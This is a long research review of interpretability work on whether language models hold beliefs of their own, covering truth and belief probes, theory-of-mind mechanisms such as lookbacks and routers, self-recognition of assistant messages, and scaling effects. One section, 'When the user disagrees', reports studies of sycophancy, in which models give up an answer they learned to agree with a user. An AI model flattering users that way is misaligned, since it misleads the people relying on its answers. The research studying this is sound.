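A coherent representation is logically consistent and stays the same when a statement is reworded. If the probe rates "The pitcher contains almond milk" and "Noor is a barista" as true, it should also rate the two joined by "and" as true. Zhu and colleagues used pairs of statements that cannot both be true, and a probe this accurate must nearly always give the two statements in a pair opposite ratings. However, they trained the probe on labels with that same pattern, so the opposite ratings are weak evidence that the model's representation is coherent. Testing the probe on negations, combinations and paraphrases would provide better evidence.

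Uniformity requires that the same representation work for different subjects. If it does, researchers can train a probe on facts they know and use it on questions where they don't know what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein see some evidence against uniformity in experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negative. One explanation Marks and Tegmark consider is that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. Zhu and colleagues found directions that carried over to other tasks, but those tasks also used short stories in which something changes. A more informative test would be to apply the oracle probe, unchanged, to "Paris is in France". If it failed, the probe would probably be detecting something the model represents only for the story.

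Use is the hardest condition to test, because a belief's effect depends on what else goes into the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to take out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark changed a model's activations along a truth direction and checked whether it still classified statements correctly.

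There is some evidence that Mistral uses the direction found by the oracle probe, since steering the model away from "oracle true" changed its answers. But the questions were about the character's belief, so they don't show that the model relies on this direction for its own conclusions. A better question would be whether a customer with an almond allergy can safely drink Noor's cappuccino. If the same steering made the model say yes, that would show that it uses the direction to work out what follows from the contents of the pitcher.

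On this evidence, the oracle probe detects a representation of what is true in the story, or of something that closely correlates with it in these stories. Calling this representation the model's own belief assumes that it would pass tests of coherence, uniformity and use, most of which would take little effort to run.

### When the user disagrees

Conversations with users allow a more direct comparison than Noor's story, because a model may have learned the answer to a question while the user believes something else. Models tend to agree with users even when they have learned a different answer, and researchers who study this tendency, called sycophancy, have had to decide what counts as the model's own view.

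To judge what a model knows, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the answer the model gives when nobody has expressed an opinion. The model counts as knowing the right answer if it assigns that answer about 2.7 times the probability of its competitors and also gives it reliably across 50 sampled replies. The researchers describe this as a practical filter, not a definition of knowledge. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice science or mathematics question as its "true belief". The researchers then write two conversations. In one, the user prefers a different option and the assistant gives in. In the other, the user prefers the model's option and the assistant agrees.

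Agreement alone doesn't show that a model has given up its own view, since the user may be right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's opinion, and finds a direction for it by comparing activations from prompts with and without that opinion. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training data in which a professor states a belief and asks the assistant for its own. In 29% of the examples labelled as not sycophantic, the assistant agrees with the professor because the professor is right, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them. But this label depends on whether the professor's claim is false, and a model that has never learned anything about the company the claim is about has no view of its own to give up.

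Activations do contain information about this conflict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted from a reasoning model's activations how strongly it leaned towards the user's suggestion at each step. The prediction explained 74% of the variation in a model with eight billion weights and 48% in the smallest model. It could work from a single signal for how far the model is giving way, without separate records of the two views. A closer equivalent of Noor's story would label each statement by whether the model endorses it when nobody has expressed an opinion, and separately by whether the user endorses it. Researchers could then try to predict both labels from the same activations.

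The models' answers suggest they handle the user's beliefs differently from a third person's. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The "I" is the user, and the correct answer is yes whether or not p is true. Average accuracy was 54.4% on first-person beliefs and 80.7% on third-person ones.

A larger study by the same group, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6%. For older models, the drops were 38.6% for the user's beliefs and 15.5% for somebody else's.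 The models tended to correct the user's false belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

This is better evidence than the oracle probe that the model has a view of its own. In Noor's story, the text is the only source of information about the pitcher, so the model would give the same answer whether it was following the text or had its own view. To contradict a user's false statement, the model has to draw on what it learned. The newer models could also set aside what they had learned when asked about Mary's belief. They did this less well when asked about the user's belief, but that may have more to do with how assistants respond to users than with confusion about who believes what. People often say "I believe that p" to assert p, and an assistant trained to be helpful may treat it as a claim to correct.

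### Acting on one's own ignorance

A model with beliefs of its own should also be able to account for what it doesn't know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on this with a text-based game. The model plays one of several characters in a room, where people come and go and move objects between containers. At the end of each scenario, it learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can give up half a point to tell another player something or ask for information, or it can pass without losing anything. If its teammate has to answer and has missed a change, the model should tell them. If the model has to answer and left the room while its teammate stayed, it should ask, because the contents may have changed since.

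Without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The most recent models did as well as people at judging what their teammate knew or believed, but none was clearly better than chance at judging whether its own information was up to date. Success at this last task didn't correlate with success at any of the others. The ten human volunteers did about equally well on all of them. When the models could reason in writing first, the best scored close to perfect on every task, including the one about their own information.

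The two kinds of task differ in whose knowledge is out of date and in whether the text describes a change. The text describes the change that the teammate missed, but when the model's own character is out of date, it mentions no change, and the model has to infer that one could have happened. Without written reasoning, models might fail at this inference even if it concerned somebody else. The people given these scenarios did make the inference, though, so the scenarios were not simply unclear.

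The result weakens the comparison between the model and an all-knowing reader. Such a reader never needs to ask anyone anything, but the model has only the information in its text. Without written reasoning, even the most recent models in Ackerman's game could not reliably take this limit into account.

### Marking words as one's own

A belief of one's own has to belong to someone, which raises the question of whether anything inside a language model distinguishes what is its own from what is not. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a simple form of this distinction. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each with a header that assigns it to the assistant, the user or the system (usually the developer's instructions). The researchers put the same short text into a message of each kind and compared the model's activations.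 They use the term "self-index" for an internal difference that sets the assistant's message apart.

Let D(A,U) be the distance between the activations for the assistant's version and the user's version, and define D(A,S) and D(U,S) in the same way, with S for the system. The measure is

R = D(U,S) / ½[D(A,U) + D(A,S)].

R is 1 if all three versions are equally far apart, and small if the user's and system's versions are close together but the assistant's is far from both. Li and colleagues calculated the corresponding ratios for the other two roles, and counted a layer as having a self-index if the assistant's ratio was the smallest in at least 80% of 75 test texts. By this standard, 13 of 25 openly available models had a self-index somewhere beyond the first third of their layers.

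Two further measures supported the distinction. The first was how much changing a message's role altered the model's next-token predictions. In models that could identify their own messages, the assistant's version typically differed from the others 5.1 times as much as the user's and system's versions differed from each other. In models with no index, the ratio was 0.46. The second measure was how long the internal difference lasted. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant's version and the others kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the user's and system's versions fell by half.

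Li and colleagues then asked the models who had written the message. Seven models could recognise the assistant's messages as their own, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. Six other models had the index but did not recognise the messages.

To test whether recognition depends on the index, the researchers edited eight directions per layer in six of the models, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. When they gave the assistant's message the values that the user's version had along these directions, the models claimed to have written it at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made all six models more likely to claim a message from the user, though the size of the effect varied widely. The edits also affected how the models played a guessing game in which a message says that its writer has picked the secret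 number. The model must work out from this message whether to guess the number or let the user guess, but it is never asked who wrote the message. Editing random directions had much less effect.

The index may depend partly on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When the model answered directly, removing this block lowered the probability that it claimed such a message as its own from 0.79 to 0.10. It still claimed 63% of the messages without the block when it could reason first.

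Even where the index is robust, it marks who said something, not whether it is true. Robin, who reads "The side gate is closed" off a worksheet, knows that she said the words but may still think the gate is open. The test texts were neutral descriptions that the models had not written, and the header alone made them the model's "own". The edits give more direct evidence that who said something is separate from whether it is true, because Li and colleagues could make a model claim or disown a message while it still correctly reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers as well as before.

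*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* examines ownership based on a text's style instead of its header. The study had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then took on each character again, or answered as the ordinary assistant, and judged whether it had written each summary. As the assistant, it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89, and the pirate's at 0.05. The judgements were asymmetric. As the pirate, the model gave 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

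For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of these claims was how much more uncertain the model was about the next word when reading the text as the assistant than as the character. Replacing the assistant with any of the 22 other characters usually made the prediction worse. This is correlational evidence that the assistant serves as a fixed point of comparison, even when the model is playing someone else. The assistant's viewpoint is therefore a better candidate for the model's "self" than the all-knowing reader's, if any viewpoint in a language model deserves that name. But the comparison measures how predictable a text is, and the assistant could find a summary easy to predict without accepting its contents.

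A model's claim to have meant something can also depend on its earlier internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Relying on an earlier internal state is closer to having a state of one's own than reading a header is, though Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. But that state is only a readiness to output "bread", which the model could have without believing anything about bread.

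To connect ownership with belief, researchers would have to vary the two together. They could put "The side gate is closed" in the assistant's message and "The side gate is open" in the user's, swap the two in half of the conversations, and later ask the model whether a dog could get out. If the model tended to answer according to the sentence in the assistant's message, and editing the self-index reversed this, then the self-index would help determine what the model relies on as well as record who spoke.

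## How does a model keep what a character believes apart from what is true?

A probe can show that a network represents both a character's belief and the truth of the story, but not how the network produces the right answer when the two conflict. To trace this, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another and check which answers change. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method to work out how a model retrieves what a particular character believes. They needed new stories because BigToM's plots are hard to change one piece at a time. In a story about opening a gate to release floodwater, for example, the rest stops making sense if the gate stays shut.

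CausalToM is a collection of stories in which each element can be changed independently. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers ask what Carla believes is in the cup or in the bottle. The right answer for the bottle is "unknown", unless the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does.

Only three of the 15 models tested exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without such additions: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The main analysis covers Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories the model answered correctly.

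### How a lookback works

The model processes the word "coffee" before it reaches the question, which could be about either character and either container. Prakash and colleagues found that the model attaches a label to such a word and later uses a copy of the label to find the word again, a process they call a lookback.

It relies on the way attention heads choose what to move. For the current position t, a head computes a query vector q, and for each earlier position s, a key vector k. The weight it gives to position s is proportional to

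exp(q·k / √d),

where d is the length of the two vectors. If both positions hold a copy of the same label, the query and the key can line up, so the weight is large and the head brings over information from the earlier position. The researchers call the earlier copy of the label the address, the later copy the pointer, and the information that the head brings over the payload.

The labels in these stories are ordering IDs, which Dai and colleagues had identified in earlier work. They record whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the text. To answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model goes through four steps:

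1. "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" each receive an ordering ID, which marks them as the second character, second container and second drink.
2. Attention heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", which binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of the same two IDs reach the last token of the prompt. They match the copies at "coffee", and a head brings back the ID "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
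4. "Second drink" matches the drink's own label at "coffee", and a head brings back the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

The model therefore determines which drink to report before it retrieves the drink's name. This order implies a testable prediction.

### Testing the steps by exchanging activations

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on two texts, then rerun it on the first, replacing some of its activations with those from the second. To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues paired the story above with one in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and Bob then fills his bottle with water. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the new one.

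They then copied the activation at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so by that depth the last token held the word. At any layer between 34 and 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong in the coffee story and doesn't appear in the tea story. The lookback account predicts this because, at those layers, the tea story's last token holds only the ID "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

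In another experiment, the researchers tested the binding by reversing the order of the two sentences in the story, making beer the second drink, and copying the activations at the drink words from this version into the original. Each position still held information about the same drink, but with the other drink's ordering IDs. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most consistently between layers 33 and 38.

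They also swapped the IDs at the characters and containers. This changed the answer only when they held the activations at the drink words fixed. Otherwise the new IDs spread to both the address and the pointer, which still matched, so the answer stayed the same. A model that had only memorised associations between names and drinks would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The labels take up only a small part of the residual stream. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues found the information at the drink words in a subspace of 14 dimensions, and the two kinds of information at the last token in subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions. A subspace is a set of directions within the activations, so exchanging the values in one leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

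None of this is specific to belief so far. Nobody refills a container in these stories, so a character may lack a belief but never holds a false one. The model could use the same lookup to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?"

### How the model uses information about who saw whom

The model must take a further step to use information about who can see whom. Suppose we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions, then ask what Bob believes the cup contains. The answer is now "coffee", although the cup's contents are bound to Carla, not Bob.

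Prakash and colleagues ran a model on a story in which one character can't see the other's actions, and replaced some of its activations with those from a story in which he can. Replacing the activations at the sentences about who sees whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement worked by itself, but replacing both sets together worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

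Another lookback would produce this result. The sentence about visibility holds an address and the question holds a matching pointer, so changing only one of them breaks the match. The researchers are less certain what the head brings over, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let a question about Bob retrieve what is bound to Carla. They tested this by blocking attention to parts of the story, and the results fit this idea, but they describe it as speculation.

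If this account is right, the model doesn't need to store a full record of Bob's beliefs as it reads. When a question about Bob arrives, it can combine what Carla did with the fact that Bob was watching. This may help explain why Zhu and colleagues could decode both of their labels with simple probes, but decoded the protagonist label less accurately than the oracle label. Their prompts never asked what Noor believed, so the model may not have needed to work it out fully.

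The evidence for false beliefs comes from BigToM, where Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of their experiments. In one, they copied the last-token activation from a story whose answer was the first of two states, "thrilling plot", into a story about milk whose answer was the second, "almond milk". When they did this at layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in the milk story. Results for the sentence about whether the character noticed the change also matched those in CausalToM.

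However, the subspaces of the model's activations that held this information differed between the two collections, although the model seems to follow the same procedure in both. A probe or steering vector fitted to one kind of story might therefore fail on another, even if the mechanism were the same.

The other two models gave similar results on CausalToM. With three characters, containers and drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none was consistently right when the story specified who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues ran all of these checks, so none is an independent replication.

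### One format for Anna's belief and the truth

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses short texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two sentences in the text varies, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the last colour. Most of the models had only been pre-trained, and they needed a few worked examples in the prompt to complete both sentences reliably.

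The researchers wanted to know whether the model stores Anna's blue in a different form from the cup's real red. They searched for the relevant part of the activations with a method called distributed alignment search. Let h be the activation at some position in the original text and h′ the activation at the corresponding position in a donor text, where the colour is different. The method replaces h with

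h_new = P·h′ + (I − P)·h,

where I leaves a vector unchanged and P keeps only the part that lies in a chosen subspace of a few dimensions. The new activation therefore matches the donor inside the subspace and the original everywhere else. Training adjusts the subspace, but not the model, until the exchange makes the model give the donor's answer as often as possible. The researchers then test the subspace on texts that played no part in the training.

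Steele and colleagues applied this method to the colour words in the text and found what they call the value slot. They trained a subspace to change the answer about Anna's belief, then used it on the colour word that answers the question about reality. It had 87% to 95% of the effect that a subspace had on the question it was trained on, measured from the effect of a random subspace, which was close to zero. If the model had separate formats for belief and reality, the subspace should have had no effect on the reality question. Training on reality and testing on belief gave similar results, as did replacing the colours with materials.

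The two values share a format but are in different places, since "blue" and "red" are different words at different positions, and each position has its own activation. Part of the result is unsurprising, because one would expect "blue" to affect a network in much the same way whether it follows "Anna believes" or "in reality". But the result counts against the idea that a model needs a special store for beliefs.

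The models use the same format for beliefs that the text implies but doesn't state. Suppose Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. Carol's belief depends on what she saw, and when the researchers changed which painter she saw, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. In the pre-trained models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs had at least 74% of its usual effect on inferred ones, and the reverse was also true. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model infers the belief through a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues described, then stores it in the same slot as a stated belief.

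### Selecting whose view to report

If the slot doesn't determine whether the model reports Anna's belief or the cup's real colour, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked at the last token of the question. They copied part of the activation from a donor text into a question that the model would otherwise answer with the cup's real colour. The donor text stated a belief about another object in a third colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green".

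The third colour distinguishes two possible effects. The model would answer "green" if the copied part carried a colour, but "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, if that part only selected the kind of information to report. The model switched to "blue" every time. Copying a corresponding subspace from texts about reality made the model answer "red" to questions about Anna's belief, again every time. The researchers call these subspaces routers.

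The two routers are largely independent. To measure this, the researchers used each router on the other's task and divided its effect by that of the correct router. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, they decided to count the routers as separate if this fraction stayed below 0.30.

| Model | Correct answers about belief / reality | Effect of the value slot across belief and reality | Effect of the belief router on the reality task | Effect of the reality router on the belief task |
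|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Other versions of Qwen showed somewhat larger cross-effects. Steele and colleagues report a maximum of 0.28 in their text, but the highest figure they list for these versions is 0.20.

Inserting something into a subspace can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Sutter and colleagues have shown that flexible enough methods can match any network to any algorithm. Steele and colleagues therefore used only linear subspaces, and also tried removing the routers without inserting anything. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced those about reality from 100% to 2%. The model tended to give the other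 colour instead. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

This is the best evidence that the model relies on these subspaces to choose an answer. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, but it answered only 60% of the belief questions and 77% of the reality questions correctly to begin with.

One control failed. Inserting the belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. Mistral scored 0.667 on this control, too close to the 0.633 for a random subspace to count as a pass. The researchers attribute the Qwen failure to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. The inserted component may therefore do more than select a point of view, which makes the removal experiment more important.

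### What happens to "separate representations"?

*Agentic Large Language Models* takes the separate decoding of belief and truth to mean that the model keeps two perspectives apart. The model's answers do keep them apart, but the interventions suggest a simpler mechanism than two complete pictures of the world, one for Anna and one for reality. The model has a common format for colours, whoever they are attributed to, and most of the separation the interventions revealed happens when the model uses the question to select one of the colours.

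Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words in an instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether each word belonged to a belief or to reality. It was right every time, at every layer from 1 to 28. This result is compatible with the shared slot and doesn't require two separate stores. One direction in the activation could record the colour, and another could record whose colour it is. A probe could then read the second direction perfectly, while an exchange along the first would change the colour in both cases.

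The model probably needs something at the word "blue", or elsewhere in its sentence, that marks the colour as Anna's, so that a question about Anna retrieves "blue" and not "red". In the terms of Prakash and colleagues, the colour would be the payload, the mark would be part of the address, and the router might be part of the pointer. Steele and colleagues consider the link between routers and pointers plausible but haven't tested it. Testing it would require intervening on the queries and keys of the attention heads.

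The claim that the separation lies in the routing is slightly too strong, because the distinction between belief and reality also exists at the colour words, though not in the subspace that controls the colour. The experiments do show that researchers can independently change the stored colours and whose view the model reports.

The two accounts also cover different parts of the problem. Steele and colleagues' main texts each have only one believer, so a signal meaning "report the belief" is enough to pick the right colour. With Bob and Carla, the model also has to select the right person, and it uses the ordering IDs to do this.

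### Paintings, memories and other people's beliefs

A belief is one of many contexts in which something can differ from reality. A cup might be blue in a painting or have been blue yesterday. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models handle these contexts in the same way. In three models with about three billion weights each, they trained a subspace to change the colour reported for one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue". They then used the subspace, unchanged, on beliefs, paintings, past events and possibilities.

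The transfer averaged 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B, 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original context. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.70, so two of the three models only just passed. Beliefs were no further from hypothetical situations than from other kinds of context, which suggests that these models handle what someone believes much as they handle what a painting depicts.

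This seems to conflict with the separate routers for belief and reality. Steele and colleagues reply that the sharing is among contexts that depart from reality, each of which is still separate from reality. Reality seems to be the default, since all the models in the main paper usually gave the real colour when the prompt was just "The cup is".

But the companion paper also reports separate routers for "Alice believes" and "Alice used to believe", two contexts that both depart from the default. Neither router affected the other's task. Steele and colleagues note that training a router to tell two such contexts apart isolates whatever distinguishes them, so the amount of sharing researchers find may depend partly on their method.

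Nested contexts also reuse the value slot. When a text describes what Ben thinks Anna believes, a subspace trained on simple beliefs has 90% of its usual effect, although this result comes from only one model. In another model, the nested belief had its own router. A model could therefore represent beliefs about beliefs without a new format for each level.

In the companion paper, the researchers also tried steering with the difference between the average activations for the two contexts, a common choice. This changed 48% of answers, but 20 random directions of the same strength changed between 16% and 58%. Comparing a steering vector with just one random direction, as researchers often do, could therefore make an ineffective vector look effective. Only subspaces found by training did clearly better than chance.

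Changing what a model reports may also leave its reasoning unchanged. In another experiment, the text gave the cup's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the cup. Intervening on another changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases.

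The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. The researchers also tried only one rule. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a steered model about the customer with the almond allergy as well as the contents of Noor's pitcher.

### Does the ability appear between 3B and 7B?

The main paper covers models with at least seven billion weights, because smaller ones couldn't do the task reliably. Steele and colleagues tested this with the story in which Carol sees only one of two painters. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. Pythia-2.8B answered with the most recent colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. Three models with seven billion weights gave the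 right answer in both orders.

Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the other models differ in design and training as well as size. The boundary also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again reached 87%, this time regardless of the order. When the text stated both a belief and a conflicting reality, the examples raised the 7B version to about 95% on questions about belief, but they didn't help the 3B version and led it to rely on the order of the sentences.

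In the companion paper, however, the three small models already had a subspace that controlled which context's colour they reported, including for beliefs. So between three and seven billion weights, models may gain the ability to use this format reliably when two values compete, but they probably don't gain the format itself.

### Is "reality" the model's own view?

These experiments show how a model separates two descriptions of a cup in a text. Both colours come from the prompt, so the model's answer about reality needn't be its own belief, just as the almond milk in Noor's pitcher wasn't. If anything, the companion paper suggests that the model treats "reality" as one more label for values in the text, though it is the label the model uses by default.

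A better test would use a prompt that doesn't state the truth. The prompt could say only that Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and ask where she thinks it is. Researchers could then insert the reality router from the cup experiments. If the model answered "Paris", the router would also give access to what the model learned in training, which would be stronger evidence that it separates the model's own view from Anna's. If the model still answered "Rome", or gave an incoherent answer, the router would probably only select among statements in the prompt.

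The texts in both of Steele and colleagues' papers are also short and built from a few templates. Neither paper tests whether the routers still work in ordinary prose where it is unclear whether a sentence reports a belief or a fact, as often happens when a narrator slips into a character's point of view. The interventions in the main paper cover only models of 7 and 14 billion weights. The same three researchers wrote both papers and dated them three days apart, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

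## Do larger models and further training sharpen the separation?

Zhu and colleagues probed two post-trained models, each with about seven billion weights, so their results can't show whether size or training affects the separation. To find out, researchers have to compare many models and decide what counts as a sharper separation.

Sharper separation could mean that a probe predicts Noor's belief more accurately. It could also mean less leakage, so that Noor's belief has less effect on the model's answers about reality or about her coworker. The directions for belief and truth could move closer to a right angle, so that pushing the activations along one wouldn't move them along the other. Or the probes could keep working when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A model could improve in one of these respects and not in the others. For instance, probes can decode two labels perfectly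 even if the labels' directions are only 30 degrees apart.

### Twelve models, two labels

Bortoletto and colleagues measured accuracy and stability under rewording in six Llama-2 and six Pythia models. The Llama-2 models had 7, 13 or 70 billion weights, with a base version (pre-training only) and a chat version at each size. The Pythia models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and only one, with 6.9 billion, had any post-training. The stories and labels were similar to those of Zhu and colleagues, but each probe used the residual stream at the final token instead of the output of one attention head.

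The oracle label was easy to decode in every model. Accuracy approached 100% within the first layers, and even the smallest Pythia model reached 95%. The protagonist label became decodable only in the middle layers, and accuracy there depended on model size. It was about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B.

Llama-2 and Pythia have activation vectors of the same length, so the gap doesn't come from one probe having more inputs. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute it to training, since Llama-2 processed two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Pythia. Llama-2 may also have seen the BigToM stories, which were released before it was. Pythia's training text is public and doesn't contain them.

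Post-training raised probe accuracy on the protagonist label by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. The 29-point figure seems to come from comparing the base and chat versions at the same layer. When each version is probed at its best layer, the gain is 20.0 points for the 7B Llama-2 model, 11.2 for the 13B and 5.0 for the 70B. Probe size can't explain these gains, because the base and chat versions have activations of the same length. The 7B chat model also did better than the 13B base model. Large models seem to get from pre-training most of what small models gain from post-training.

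The researchers also fitted curves to the best accuracies. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size in the base models and linearly with size in the Llama-2 chat models. But Llama-2 comes in only three sizes, and a rising straight line must eventually pass 100%, so the fits are weak evidence about larger models.

### A near-perfect score from a very small model

Pythia-70M has six layers and activations of only 512 numbers. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave it BigToM's two-option questions about belief, it was right 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Yet the oracle probe scored 95% on its activations, close to the 97.8% that Zhu and colleagues reported for Mistral. If the score is evidence that Mistral has beliefs about the story, it is nearly as strong evidence that Pythia-70M does, even though Pythia-70M shows no sign of following the story.

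The probe may be detecting a later mention or a bad outcome, since either would fit the labels. The way researchers split examples between training and testing could also explain its accuracy. Each scenario yields four examples, so three of Noor's might be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. The statement about almond milk has the same oracle label whether or not Noor saw the swap. A probe that has memorised the label from one version will therefore label the other correctly, even if the network represents nothing about what happened in the scenario.

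The same memorising would mislead a probe for Noor's belief. If the activations hold the two separate facts (which milk the statement names and whether Noor was watching) but not their combination, a linear probe's scores obey

score(oat, missed) = score(oat, saw) + score(almond, missed) − score(almond, saw).

The probe learned in training that the first two examples on the right are false and the last is true, so it gives the first two negative scores and the last a positive one. The score for the remaining example must then be negative, which means "false", but Noor does believe that the pitcher contains oat milk. The same calculation gives the wrong answer whichever of the four examples is in the test set.

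This might explain why the probes for the protagonist label did worse than chance in the early layers of every model. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that probes trained for fewer than ten steps scored at chance. A probe that memorised parts of each scenario would score at chance before it had memorised anything and below chance afterwards. They add that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and replaced every accuracy below 50% with 50%.

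That is a conjecture, since it depends on how the researchers split the data. Keeping all four versions of a scenario on the same side of the split would test it. If it is right, the oracle scores are too high and the protagonist scores too low. Either way, the oracle score is near its maximum in every model, so it can't show any effect of size or training. The only improvement Bortoletto and colleagues measured is in decoding what the character believes.

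### What the controls rule out

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls to exclude spurious results, such as a probe that mistakes a useless by-product for Noor's belief.

In the first control, new probes trained on randomly shuffled protagonist labels scored at chance in all twelve models. This result was guaranteed, because nothing predicts a shuffled label on a new example. Hewitt and Liang's original control is more demanding, because they gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed on new sentences by memorising the words. Shuffling also can't detect a by-product, because a by-product is a real feature of the network, and shuffling the labels removes its correlation with them too.

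In the other, more informative control, the researchers kept only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components of each activation, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes generally recovered most of their accuracy from far fewer components than the full vector has. This makes it less likely that large models score higher merely because their probes have more weights to fit. It also suggests that the information about Noor's belief is stronger than one might expect of a by-product.

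To test for by-products, researchers could add an irrelevant fact to the story, such as whether a musician in the café is playing jazz or blues, and train a probe on the "exclusive or" of that fact and the milk named in the statement. If this combination were as easy to decode as Noor's belief, the belief probe's success would be much weaker evidence that the model represents beliefs.

### Small changes to the prompt

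Bortoletto and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. They put ten random tokens before the statement, added a second statement from an unrelated story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or explicitly gave the character's initial belief ("Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk").

Only the last change raised accuracy on the protagonist label. The other three generally lowered it, including the change about time, which the researchers had expected to help by removing an ambiguity. Adding an unrelated statement lowered accuracy in every model, including Llama-2-70B-chat. The oracle probes' accuracy fell only slightly, to about 95% at worst.

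*Agentic Large Language Models* cites this work for the claim that the quality and reliability of belief representations increase with model size and instruction tuning. The results support an increase in quality, if that means accuracy, but not in reliability, because the larger and post-trained models were still sensitive to changes that don't affect Noor's belief.

### Steering without a bias towards the earlier state

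Steering had helped DeepSeek on stories where the character missed the change but made it worse on those where she saw it. Bortoletto and colleagues used a different method, contrastive activation addition, and accuracy rose on both. They took pairs of texts with the same story p but different endings, a positive example c⁺ and a negative one c⁻, and averaged the difference in the residual stream a at layer ℓ:

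v(ℓ) = mean of [a(ℓ)(p, c⁺) − a(ℓ)(p, c⁻)].

They then added a multiple of v(ℓ) at every token the model wrote after the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers on the Forward Belief task, before and after steering:

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 66 | 44 → 71 | 44 → 54 |
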